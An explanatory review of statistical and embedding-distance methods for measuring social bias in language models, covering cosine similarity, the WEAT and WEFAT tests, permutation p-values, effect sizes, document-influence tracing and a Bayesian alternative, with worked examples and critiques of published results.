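# Statistical and embedding-distance methods for measuring social bias in language models

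## Background on social bias, embeddings and significance tests

Social bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how the model represents or treats social groups, such as genders or ethnic groups, that people judge unfair or harmful. Language models learn the associations in the human writing they are trained on, along with its grammar and facts. Researchers measure the resulting bias mainly by computing distances between the vectors (lists of numbers) that a model assigns to words or texts, or by running statistical tests on what the model predicts, chooses or writes.

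In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) tested whether a model links careers with men and family life with women. Their word lists, which psychologists had already used on people, contained eight male names (such as John, Paul and Mike), eight female names (such as Amy, Joan and Lisa), eight career words (such as "salary" and "office") and eight family words (such as "wedding" and "cousins").

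A link between male names and career words can be measured in a model's vectors, its word probabilities or its output. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) sorts the known measures into these three groups. In the vectors, the link would place male names closer to career words than female names are. In the probabilities, it would make a career word more likely to complete "The man was known for" than "The woman was known for". In the output, it would appear in the text the model writes for a user. The paper gives the example of a request for advice, made once for a male data engineer and once for a female one. The man's answer begins with finding useful data sources, while the woman's is about developing technical skills, as if only he already had them.

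A researcher's access to a model often determines where they can look for bias. Anyone who can query the model can collect its output, but its vectors and probabilities are available only to people who have the model itself or whose provider exposes them.

### Kinds of measure and kinds of harm

An intrinsic measure of bias uses a model's vectors or word probabilities without applying the model to a task, while an extrinsic measure uses what a system does in a task, such as sorting job applications. Some researchers, as Gallegos and colleagues note, instead call bias intrinsic when it is present in a model after general training, and extrinsic when it appears after further training for a particular task. Intrinsic measures are attractive because researchers can compute them before anyone has decided what the model is for. But a vector can harm people only when a system uses it, so an intrinsic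 result is at best a warning about behaviour that someone still has to observe.

Many studies of bias do not state which kind of harm they address. Researchers usually distinguish representational from allocational harm. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) defines representational harm as the harm a system causes by demeaning or ignoring social groups. For example, a model might associate "Muslim" with "terrorist", or answer "I'm an autistic dad" with "I'm sorry to hear that". Allocational harm is an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, such as jobs or loans. It can be direct, when a system treats applicants differently because of their group, or indirect, when the system relies on a seemingly neutral proxy for the group.

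Representational harm often contributes to the second kind, though *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) treats it as damaging in its own right. There is less agreement on how to classify differences in how well a system works for different groups. Some language-identification software, for instance, fails to recognise African-American English as English more often than it fails on the standard variety. Gallegos and colleagues classify this as representational harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* puts it in a separate category, "capability fairness", and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) likewise has a third category, quality of service.

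*Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) points out that many bias measures look at a model's predictions, while allocational harm comes from the decisions people make with those predictions. Suppose a model scores five men at 9, 9, 5, 5 and 5 and five women at 7, 7, 7, 6 and 6. Both groups average 6.6, so comparing averages shows no difference between them, but an employer who interviews the two highest scorers will see only men.

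### How words become vectors

Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists developed this idea, called the distributional hypothesis, in the 1950s, and every vector in this field depends on it. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic, served over rice and praised for its leaves, will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear in similar contexts.

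A computer can make the same guess by counting. For each word it takes a window of text, say four words to either side, and tallies which other words fall inside. The row of tallies is the word's vector, or embedding. Here are some invented counts for three words, with only two neighbours tallied:

| Word | Times near "office" | Times near "home" |
|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 |
| Amy | 3 | 4 |
| salary | 12 | 5 |

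The usual measure of closeness between two such vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. To get it, multiply the matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

For "John" and "salary", the numerator is 4 × 12 + 3 × 5 = 63. The vectors have lengths 5 and 13, so the cosine is 63/65, or 0.97. For "Amy" and "salary", the numerator is 3 × 12 + 4 × 5 = 56, and the cosine is 56/65, or 0.86. In this tiny collection of texts, "salary" is closer to "John" than to "Amy".

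Without dividing by the lengths, common words would look similar to every other word, because they have large counts with nearly everything. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Using Wikipedia counts for the neighbours "pie", "data" and "computer", Jurafsky and Martin get 0.996 for "information" and "digital" and 0.018 for "information" and "cherry". Most cases are far less clear-cut, and a single cosine of 0.4 has no obvious meaning. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on comparisons between cosines.

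Vectors of raw counts are unwieldy because they have one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and nearly all the entries are zero. Later methods learn short vectors, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers. Word2vec gives each word random numbers, then adjusts them as it processes a body of text. When "apricot" appears next to "jam", it moves their vectors closer together and moves the vector for "apricot" away from those of a few randomly chosen words. GloVe, the method used in the first association tests on vectors, learns from co-occurrence statistics for the whole collection of text. The version that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used has 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million distinct words and symbols, and was trained on about 840 billion words of web text. Neither program is given explicit information about gender, but if people write about John at the office and Amy at home, the vectors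 will reflect that difference.

Both methods produce static vectors, one per word, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer accessory. Names can be ambiguous too, since "Will" is also an ordinary word. In one analysis, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues removed the fifth of their names whose vectors least resembled those of names.

BERT and the large language models that followed it compute a context-dependent vector for each occurrence of a word. Each layer of the model recalculates every word's vector using the words around it, so "mouse" gets a different vector beside "cheese" than beside "keyboard". Researchers call these vectors hidden states. They describe usage much better than static vectors do, but they make bias harder to measure because a name like "Amy" no longer has a single vector. The researcher must choose a sentence containing the name and a layer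 to read the vector from, and either choice can change the measured bias.

### What a significance test can tell

Two names can differ in their closeness to "salary" for reasons unrelated to gender, such as one of them belonging to a famous banker. Researchers therefore average over lists of names and test whether the gap between the averages is larger than an arbitrary split of the same names would produce.

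Suppose six names have these scores (again invented), where a higher number means the name's vector lies closer to career words than to family words. John has 0.31, Paul 0.27 and Mike 0.20, an average of 0.26. Amy has 0.22, Joan 0.14 and Lisa 0.12, an average of 0.16. The gap between the averages is 0.10.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no real difference, which here means that the labels "male" and "female" have nothing to do with the scores. If it holds, any other split of the six names into two groups of three was just as likely to give a gap this large. A permutation test computes the gap for every possible split. There are 20 ways to pick three names out of six, and two of them give a gap of at least 0.10: the real grouping and the one that swaps Mike and Amy. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis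 is true, which here is 2/20, or 0.10. It is commonly misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not significant.

An effect size describes how large the difference is, whatever the p-value. It is often the difference in averages divided by a standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores scatter. The six scores have a standard deviation of about 0.067, so the difference of 0.10 gives an effect size of about 1.5. The best-known effect size of this type is Cohen's d, for which psychologists conventionally treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

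The example has a very large effect but no significant result because it uses only six names. Even if all three men had outscored all three women, one of the 20 possible groupings would have matched the result, giving a p-value of exactly 0.05. These six names therefore cannot produce a p-value below 0.05, however strong the link between men and careers.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. This test has zero power to detect a difference of any size. Eight names on each side allow 12,870 groupings, so the lowest possible p-value drops to about 0.00008. Power also rises with the size of the true difference and falls as the scores vary more.

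This is why a non-significant result does not show that there is no difference. It would be wrong to report "no gender bias, p = 0.10" from the six names, because such a small test can easily miss a real difference. To argue that bias is absent or too small to matter, a researcher has to show that the test was likely to detect the smallest difference that would matter. Conversely, with many thousands of texts, a difference too small to affect anyone can be highly significant, and only the effect size shows how small it is.

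### The Implicit Association Test

Psychologists studied these associations in people well before anyone looked for them in vectors. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced the Implicit Association Test, which measures how fast people sort words into categories by pressing keys. The idea is that people find it easier to use the same key for two categories when they already associate them.

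In a version of the Implicit Association Test about gender and careers, names and words appear one at a time on a screen, and the participant sorts each by pressing a left or right key as quickly as possible. After practicing with names alone and words alone, the participant sorts both together, using the left key for male names and career words and the right key for female names and family words. The names then swap sides, and after more practice the participant does a second combined task, in which male names share a key with family words and female names with career words. Some participants do the two combined tasks in the opposite order so that the experimenters can check whether order matters.

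The score is the standardised difference between the average response times in the two combined tasks. Someone who responds faster when men are paired with careers gets a score in that direction. *The Implicit Association Test* (Ratliff and Smith, 2024) describes how psychologists still disagree about what the score reflects.

Greenwald and colleagues first tried the method on an uncontroversial subject, flowers and insects. Thirty-two students sorted these together with pleasant and unpleasant words, and were much faster when flowers shared a key with pleasant words (effect size 1.35). In a later online study, 38,797 people took the gender and career version. They associated female names more closely with family, with an effect size of 0.72.

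Because word vectors have no response times, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used cosine similarity instead, assuming that a quick response and a high cosine both reflect closeness in meaning. They called their method the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT).

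## The Word Embedding Association Test

WEAT compares two lists of target words, such as male and female names, by how close each lies to two lists of attribute words, such as career and family words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the final version of their 2016 preprint in the journal *Science* in 2017, under the title *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. (Caliskan is the Caliskan-Islam of the preprint.)

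### From cosines to an effect size

Call the target lists X and Y, and the attribute lists A and B. The association score of a word w is its mean cosine similarity to the words in A minus its mean cosine similarity to the words in B:

$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

If A contains career words and B family words, a name with a positive score lies closer to careers. One score means little by itself, because nearly all names, male and female, might lie closer to family words. The test statistic therefore adds up the scores in one target list and subtracts those in the other:

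$$S(X,Y)=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)-\sum_{y\in Y}s(y)$$

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, work through an example with four target words. X contains "he" and "man", Y contains "she" and "woman", and A and B contain two stereotyped words each. The word "he" has cosine similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 with the words in A, and 0.2 and 0.1 with the words in B, so its association score is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. The other scores are 0.3 for "man", −0.6 for "woman" and −0.3 for "she". The test statistic is (0.5 + 0.3) − (−0.6 − 0.3) = 1.7.

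The p-value comes from a permutation test like the one on the six names above. It is the share of equal splits of the target words that have a larger statistic than the real split:

$$p=\Pr_i\left[S(X_i,Y_i)>S(X,Y)\right]$$

The test is one-sided, so it detects only a difference in the direction the researcher predicted. A strong link in the opposite direction gives a p-value close to 1. The paper's text describes reshuffling the attribute words, but its formula reshuffles the target words. R-universe's *Tools and replication materials for Caliskan, Bryson, and Narayanan (2017)* (2024), the documentation of an R package for repeating the analysis, confirms that the attribute words stay fixed.

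Four target words allow only six splits. The real split has the largest statistic, so no split exceeds it and the formula gives a p-value of zero, which is far too low for so little data. The supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, a later study that applies the test to sentences, avoids this by also counting splits that equal the real result. This includes the real split itself, so the p-value becomes 1/6, or about 0.17.

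Longer lists allow too many splits to compute. With 25 flowers and 25 insects, there are about 126 trillion. According to the same supplement, the original program drew 100,000 splits at random, fitted a normal (bell-shaped) curve to their statistics and read the p-value from the curve's tail. This is how the paper can report p-values near one in ten million from only 100,000 draws.

The effect size is the difference between the two lists' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words:

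$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{std-dev}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}$$

In the four-word example, the means are 0.4 and −0.45, which differ by 0.85. The standard deviation has two common definitions. The population version divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of words, four, and is 0.444, which gives an effect size of about 1.92. The sample version divides by three instead and is 0.512, which gives about 1.66. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak report 1.93, evidently using the population version with a small rounding difference.

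The formula in the paper doesn't specify whether to use the sample or population standard deviation, though the original program used the sample version. With eight words in each list, the two effect sizes differ by only about 3 per cent, but with very short lists a researcher has to state which version was used to avoid ambiguity. Because the standard deviation is calculated over both lists together, it grows as their scores move apart. This limits the effect size to 2 with the population version, or 1.94 with the sample version and 16 words in total.

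The test statistic is also easy to confuse with the effect size in software output. WEFE, a library for measuring bias in word vectors, returns the test statistic unless the user requests the effect size. In its documentation's example, the test statistic is 0.463 and the effect size is 0.451. In the four-word example, they are 1.7 and 1.92.

### The original results

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on the GloVe vectors described above. They downloaded ready-made vectors and took their word lists from published psychology studies, which left them little room to influence the result. They chose Implicit Association Tests that covered general social attitudes and used words instead of pictures.

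Many of the African American names in the original race study were too rare in the web text to have usable vectors, so the researchers dropped them and an equal number of randomly chosen European American names. This left 32 of the 50 names on each side.

They repeated the tests with word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of news. The table gives the effect sizes for five of the eight human tests they reproduced.

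| Target words | Attribute words | People | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female words | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

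With GloVe, all eight results were significant and in the same direction as in people. With word2vec, the difference between young and old people's names disappeared. Caliskan and colleagues point out that this test has short lists and that names such as "Mortimer" and "Ethel" are rare in a smaller collection of text, which makes their vectors noisier. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that a missing association may reflect too little text rather than an absence of prejudice.

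Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the human and WEAT effect sizes in the table, for example to conclude that web text links men with careers two and a half times as strongly as people do, because the "subjects" in their experiments are words. The effect size describes a difference relative to the variation in response times in the human studies, but relative to the variation among words in WEAT. The vectors merge the writing of everyone whose text was in the collection, so the result resembles an average over those authors and contains no information about how much they differ from one another. People who write on the web also don't represent any particular population.

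The p-values differ in the same way. A low p-value in a human study is evidence that the result would hold for other people like the participants, while one in WEAT concerns only how the scores divide between the two word lists. The career test has the weakest effect of the five in people and the strongest in GloVe, and we can't tell why from these numbers. The table does support the conclusion that the effects in people and in GloVe have the same direction.

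There is also some doubt about which kind of human attitude the vectors reflect. The Implicit Association Test tries to capture associations that people don't express deliberately, but the text that shapes the vectors also includes opinions people state openly. For this reason, *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that WEAT measures a mixture of explicit and implicit bias.

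Caliskan and colleagues also tested names from an experiment on hiring. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés, changing only the names, and found that applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to be offered an interview than those with African American names. In the GloVe vectors, the European American names were also closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant and unpleasant words. Caliskan and colleagues treat this as further evidence that implicit bias contributed to the employers' choices. The evidence is weak, because the vectors contain no information about those employers, but it does show that the same African American names have less pleasant associations in ordinary text.

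The paper also raises the possibility that the statistics of language reflect every implicit human bias. Eight tests, chosen partly because their word lists were available, provide little support for such a broad claim. Other researchers have since used the paper's ten tests (the eight compared with human results and two on the hiring names) as a standard dataset, and *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) extended them to other languages.

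### The factual association test

Some associations in the vectors match real statistics. Most nurses are women, so a vector for "nurse" that lies close to female words could reflect text that accurately describes the workforce. To study this, Caliskan and colleagues devised a companion method, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It uses one list of target words and pairs each with a real-world number, such as the percentage of workers in an occupation who are women.

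Each target word gets its own normalised score:

$$n(w)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\operatorname{std-dev}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

The numerator is the association score from WEAT. The denominator is the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all the attribute words, whereas WEAT's effect size uses the variation among target words. The researcher then fits a line that predicts the real-world numbers from the resulting scores. The null hypothesis is that the scores and the real-world numbers are unrelated.

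Caliskan and colleagues took the share of women in 50 occupations from US labour statistics for 2015. Because the GloVe vectors cover only single words, they shortened titles such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and left out occupations that they couldn't shorten sensibly. The correlation between the scores and the share of women was 0.90, which means that a straight line based on the scores accounts for about 81 per cent of the variation among these occupations. They did the same for 50 first names that both men and women have, such as "Kelly" and "Jamie", using the 1990 US census, and found a correlation of 0.84.

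The high correlation does not show that the vectors represent the labour market accurately, because correlation is unaffected by changes of scale. Suppose that women hold 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the jobs in three occupations. Scores of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 would correlate perfectly with those percentages, but so would scores of −1, 0 and 1. The vectors could therefore rank occupations correctly while greatly exaggerating the differences between them. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak cite earlier research that found this kind of exaggeration in text, where female words and female occupations are associated far more strongly than the real distribution of jobs would justify.

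### Stereotype or accurate record

Neither test can separate a stereotype from a fact. The association score for "nurse" might reflect reports about a mostly female profession, jokes about male nurses, or both, and the cosines could be identical in each case. In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post about the preprint, the Princeton research centre CITP also argues that some biases are prejudices and others are facts about the world, and that algorithms have no good way to tell them apart.

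Whether an association is harmful can depend on its use. In the preprint, Caliskan and colleagues contrast a program that judges job applicants, which should not rely on the link between gender and occupation, with a historian who needs that link to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did a certain kind of work. The accuracy of an association is therefore not enough to justify using it. Even if women hold 10 per cent of the jobs in an occupation, that figure gives no information about the ability of a particular woman who applies.

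Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", and in 2016 Google Translate translated two Turkish sentences with this pronoun as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." When Caliskan and colleagues tested all 50 occupations, the program used "he" for most of them and "she" for about a quarter. The gender association of each occupation in the GloVe vectors predicted the pronoun almost perfectly. Because the program had to use one pronoun each time, it could always use the pronoun of an occupation's majority gender, even when that majority was modest.

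The preprint draws the stronger conclusion that "bias is meaning" and that removing bias from vectors inevitably removes information. It favors leaving the vectors alone and controlling how a system acts on them. In a comment on the blog post, the computer scientist Hal Daumé objected that gender may be correlated with "doctor" without being part of what the word means. Bryson replied that a term's meaning is exactly the expectations people have for its use, but allowed that calling all bias meaning might go too far.

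The association scores can't settle this disagreement, because both views are compatible with the same cosines. Daumé's objection seems right for ordinary speech, where calling a woman a doctor involves no contradiction. The phrase does not appear in the author manuscript of the *Science* article, and the title also changed, from the claim that language "necessarily" contains human biases to the claim that it contains "human-like" ones.

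### Tracing a score to its training texts

Another reader of the blog post worried that an article complaining about the association between men and programming would only strengthen it, since the words would appear together again. It is possible to check such cases by finding out how much each document contributes to a WEAT score. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, define the contribution of a document p as

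$$\Delta_p B=B(w)-B(\tilde w)$$

where B is the effect size, w stands for the vectors trained on the whole collection, and w̃ for those trained on the collection without p. A positive number means that the document raises the score.

The obvious way to compute this is to remove one document, train all the vectors again and repeat for every document. That was impossible for Brunet and colleagues, who had about 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. But the co-occurrence counts that GloVe learns from are simply the sum of the counts in each article. They could subtract one article's counts and then estimate how far each word's vector would move:

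$$\tilde w_i\approx w_i-\frac{1}{V}H_i^{-1}\left[\nabla L(\tilde X_i,w)-\nabla L(X_i,w)\right]$$

Here V is the number of words in the vocabulary, and X_i and X̃_i are the counts for word i with and without the article. L is GloVe's training error for that word, ∇L is the slope of the error, and H_i describes its curvature. Training moves a word's vector to a point where the error is lowest and the slope is zero. Removing an article changes the slope slightly, and the formula estimates how far the vector must move to reach the new lowest point. Brunet and colleagues treated GloVe's other learned numbers as fixed, which let them estimate this movement separately for each word, and only for the 32 words in the test.

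They examined the link between gender and the sciences or arts, which had an average effect size of 1.14 in the newspaper vectors. To check their estimates, they removed groups of articles and trained new vectors. Removing single articles would not have worked, because GloVe starts from random numbers, so the effect size varies between training runs by more than a typical article could change it. Across all their experiments, which included a second test and a collection of Wikipedia articles, the estimates accounted for at least 98.5 per cent of the variation in the actual results.

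Removing the 1,000 newspaper articles that contributed most to the score, about 0.07 per cent of the collection, reversed the association, so that science words were closer to female words than arts words were. Removing 10,000 articles at random made no significant difference. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most in GloVe also reduced the effect size in word2vec, a different embedding method, from 1.35 to 0.11.

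Most of the influential articles have the content one would expect. Obituaries of male astronomers raised the score, as did an article listing new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. Interviews with women who were doctors or scientists lowered it, as did "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", an article about unequal pay and recognition. That article weakened the association even though it described a gender gap, presumably because it put female words near scientific ones.

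Other cases are harder to explain. A guide to events on Long Island raised the score even though it mentioned an astronomy event hosted by a women's science group. Some influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only related words. A search for articles where the test words appear together would have missed them.

Many of the influential articles concerned astronomy or contained the word "hers". "Astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their lists, and Brunet and colleagues found that removing articles moved rare words' vectors much more than common ones. Rare words count as much as common ones in a list's average, so a few articles that shift "astronomy" or "hers" can shift the whole score. Someone could therefore make a collection of text look less biased by removing a few well-chosen articles.

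## What the test's p-value and effect size show

WEAT's p-value depends on which words the test reshuffles, so a low p-value does not prove that a bias exists. The effect size depends on how widely the words' scores vary, so it is not a direct measure of the bias's magnitude.

### What the permutation test assumes

WEAT's permutation test reshuffles only the target words, which in the career test are sixteen male and female names. If these names were a random sample, a low p-value would mean that other names would probably give a similar result. But psychologists chose them for an experiment, so extending the result to other names requires a judgement that these are typical. The p-value is no evidence that other career words would give a similar result, because the test does not reshuffle those words.

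Phipson and Smyth (2010) point out in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that permutation tests also assume the items are independent and interchangeable if the null hypothesis is true. Words on one topic fit this assumption poorly. "Algebra" and "geometry" appear in similar texts, so their vectors and scores are similar. Eight such words therefore carry less information than eight unrelated ones, but the p-value calculation doesn't adjust for this.

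The number of target words limits how low the p-value can go:

| Target words in each list | Possible splits | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00008 |

These limits apply only if the calculation includes the real split, which WEAT's formula leaves out. Phipson and Smyth show that the resulting p-values of zero are always a mistake. When a program draws m splits at random and b of them do at least as well as the real one, they recommend

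$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

With 100,000 random splits, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.00001. Caliskan and colleagues reported much lower p-values, which are reliable only if their fitted normal curve is accurate far beyond where most of the splits fell.

*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that WEAT, like other significance tests, can confirm that a stereotype is present but can't prove that it is absent.

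### One target word on each side

The effect size is flawed, most visibly when the word lists are very short. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that when each target list has only one word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, whatever the words are.

Call the two words' association scores s₁ and s₂. The numerator of the effect size is s₁ − s₂. The mean of the two scores is halfway between them, so each lies |s₁ − s₂|/2 from the mean, and that distance is also their standard deviation (in the population version). The effect size is then

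$$d=\frac{s_1-s_2}{|s_1-s_2|/2}=\pm 2$$

When each target list contains one word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, unless the two words' scores are equal, which leaves it undefined. With the sample standard deviation, it is 1.41 or −1.41 instead. The attribute lists can be any length because the proof uses only the two final scores. In one of the paper's examples, "dog" and "cat" differ by 0.001 in their association with "womanly" and "manly", and the effect size is 2.

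Ethayarajh and colleagues used such cases to show how a researcher could get a desired result by choosing the attribute words. The table gives their three comparisons of "door" with "curtain". The last column gives the results recalculated to count the real split.

| Attribute words | Test statistic | Effect size | Published p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
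| girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| woman, man | 0.071 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

According to the first row, "door" is more male than "curtain", but according to the third, it is more female. The paper reports both associations as highly significant and the second row as inconclusive.

The significance is an artefact of the formula. Two target words allow only two splits, the real one and its reverse, whose statistic has the opposite sign. If the real statistic is positive, neither split exceeds it, and the formula gives a p-value of 0/2. Counting the real split makes the p-value 1/2, so no pair of single words can produce a significant result. The second row differs from the first only because the female word comes first. "Door" is closer to "boyish" than "curtain" is, and swapping the two attribute words would have given an effect size of 2 and a published p-value of 0.

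The paper therefore shows that replacing "masculine" with "man" can reverse the bias measured between the same pair of words, but not that someone can manufacture a significant bias between two words when the p-value is calculated correctly. The permutation test can't detect this reversal because it holds the attribute words fixed. Longer attribute lists reduce the influence of any one word, but researchers still choose which words to include.

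### Whether averaging creates false confidence

WEAT averages each target word's cosines into one score and runs its test on those scores. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that this hides the variation in the individual cosines and discards information about how many there were, and so "tends to manufacture false confidence".

To demonstrate it, they simulated vectors with no bias. They took sixteen imaginary target words and two lists of eight attribute words, and drew all 256 cosine distances (1 minus the cosine similarity) from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08. In the 2023 preprint they say that they deliberately picked "a rather unusual" sample as their example, with a test statistic of 0.39 and an effect size of 1.27. They then repeated the simulation 10,000 times and reported that about 38 per cent of the samples had an effect size at least as extreme.

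If that were right, an effect size of 1.27 would mean almost nothing. But it can't be right for the effect size as WEAT defines it. For two equal lists with N words in total, the effect size d (in the population version) converts exactly into the t statistic, the standard measure for comparing two averages:

$$t=d\sqrt{\frac{N-2}{4-d^2}}$$

For d = 1.27 and N = 16, t is about 3.1. If the sixteen scores are independent, chance produces a t at least that far from zero, in either direction, a little under 1 per cent of the time.

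The journal version, published in 2024, repeats the figure of 38 per cent. But when it reshuffles the example's own sixteen words, it reports a p-value of 0.0086 for the same effect size, as the formula predicts. The graph behind the 38 per cent has an axis that runs to 5, although the effect size can't exceed 2. The simulation probably computed some other quantity.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also tested the individual distances in their example. The difference between the two target lists had a p-value of 0.02 for distance to the first attribute list and 0.22 for distance to the second. The 0.02 is about twice the p-values from reshuffling shown in their graphs (0.011 and 0.0086), not more than ten times as high, as they state. WEAT tests the difference between these two differences, which neither of their tests does. That quantity is 0.39/8, or about 0.049, and in their simulation it varies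 by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. This gives a p-value of about 0.015 from the individual distances, close to the 0.011 from the averages.

Averaging does not create extra false positives in this simulation. When there is no bias, the sixteen averages are independent and interchangeable, so the permutation test gives a p-value below 0.05 at most 5 per cent of the time.

Averaging over more attribute words can raise the effect size. Suppose that two target lists differ by 0.04 in their mean association scores, and that individual cosines vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.08. The typical effect size is about 0.9 with eight words in each attribute list and about 1.3 with 25, because averaging over more words makes the scores vary less. The 0.04 difference is the same in both cases, so Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak are right that a "large" effect size can accompany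 a very small difference in the vectors.

*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) notes that a large effect size does not guarantee greater statistical significance. An effect size of 1.27 gives a p-value below 0.01 with eight target words on each side, but about 0.18 with three.

### A Bayesian model of individual distances

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak instead model every distance separately, using a Bayesian analysis. The analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what is plausible before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior, which describes what is plausible afterwards. This gives a range of likely values for each average distance.

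The model sorts the attribute words into four categories for each target word. For "muslim", the first contains words from the stereotype about Muslims, such as "terrorist", and the second contains words from stereotypes about other religions, such as "greedy". The other two categories are controls. One contains words about people that carry no obvious stereotype, and the other contains neutral words such as "table" and "walk". If the vectors contain the stereotype, "muslim" should be closer to the first category than to the other three.

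Each distance between a target word w and an attribute word in category c varies around an average for that word and category, and those averages vary around an overall average for the category:

$$\text{distance}\sim\text{Normal}(m_{w,c},\,\sigma),\qquad m_{w,c}\sim\text{Normal}(M_c,\,\tau_c)$$

Here σ is the scatter of individual distances and τ is the scatter of target words within a category. The prior for each overall average M is centred on 1, the cosine distance between unrelated vectors, with a standard deviation of 0.3. These two levels make the model hierarchical, so when a target word has only a few distances, the model moves its estimate towards the overall average. This keeps one odd word from producing an extreme result.

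An earlier study had treated an average cosine similarity of about 0.14 as evidence of religious bias in vectors trained on Reddit posts. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found that 44 per cent of the cosines between religious words and neutral control words were further from zero than that.

They applied the model to vectors trained on news, web pages and Reddit. In all three, the target words for a religion were not systematically closer to that religion's stereotype than to those of other religions. In the Reddit vectors, gendered words were on average about 0.6 from both the matching and the opposite gender stereotype, and about 0.9 from the control words. They were close to gender stereotypes in general, but not clearly closer to the expected one. Even flowers and insects, the least controversial of the original tests, showed only small differences from neutral words.

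The model also showed a problem with a method for removing bias from vectors. In the Reddit vectors, the method brought the overall averages for religion closer together, but it also moved the control words, which needed no correction, and left the relative distances for "muslim" unchanged.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak conclude that with word lists this short there is usually no strong reason to claim a systematic bias. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They mostly judge differences by whether two 89 per cent intervals overlap, which they call a crude approximation, and two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the two estimates is clearly not zero. Their model also has no term for individual attribute words, so it treats the 15 distances for "greedy" in the religion data, one for each target word, as unrelated observations. Their control words are still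 an improvement, because WEAT alone does not show how close two unrelated words normally are.

### SD-WEAT

In *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models*, Gray, Milanova and Wu (2024) wanted a test that doesn't require two opposed lists of attribute words, because some categories have no natural opposites. Words for age, for example, might cover infants, young people, the middle-aged and the elderly.

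SD-WEAT keeps the target lists but puts all the attribute words into one pool. It draws four words at random from the pool, splits them into two pairs and calculates the usual effect size, repeating this 100 times. It reports the standard deviation of the 100 effect sizes rather than their average, which would be close to zero because the pairs are random and positive and negative values roughly cancel. To judge whether the standard deviation is high, the researchers ran the same procedure with attribute words drawn at random from the whole GloVe vocabulary.

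Across the ten original tests, SD-WEAT scores correlated with WEAT's effect sizes at 0.79, but SD-WEAT scores depended less on the choice of attribute list. For the same European American and African American names, two different lists of pleasant and unpleasant words give WEAT effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 and SD-WEAT scores of 0.96 and 0.98.

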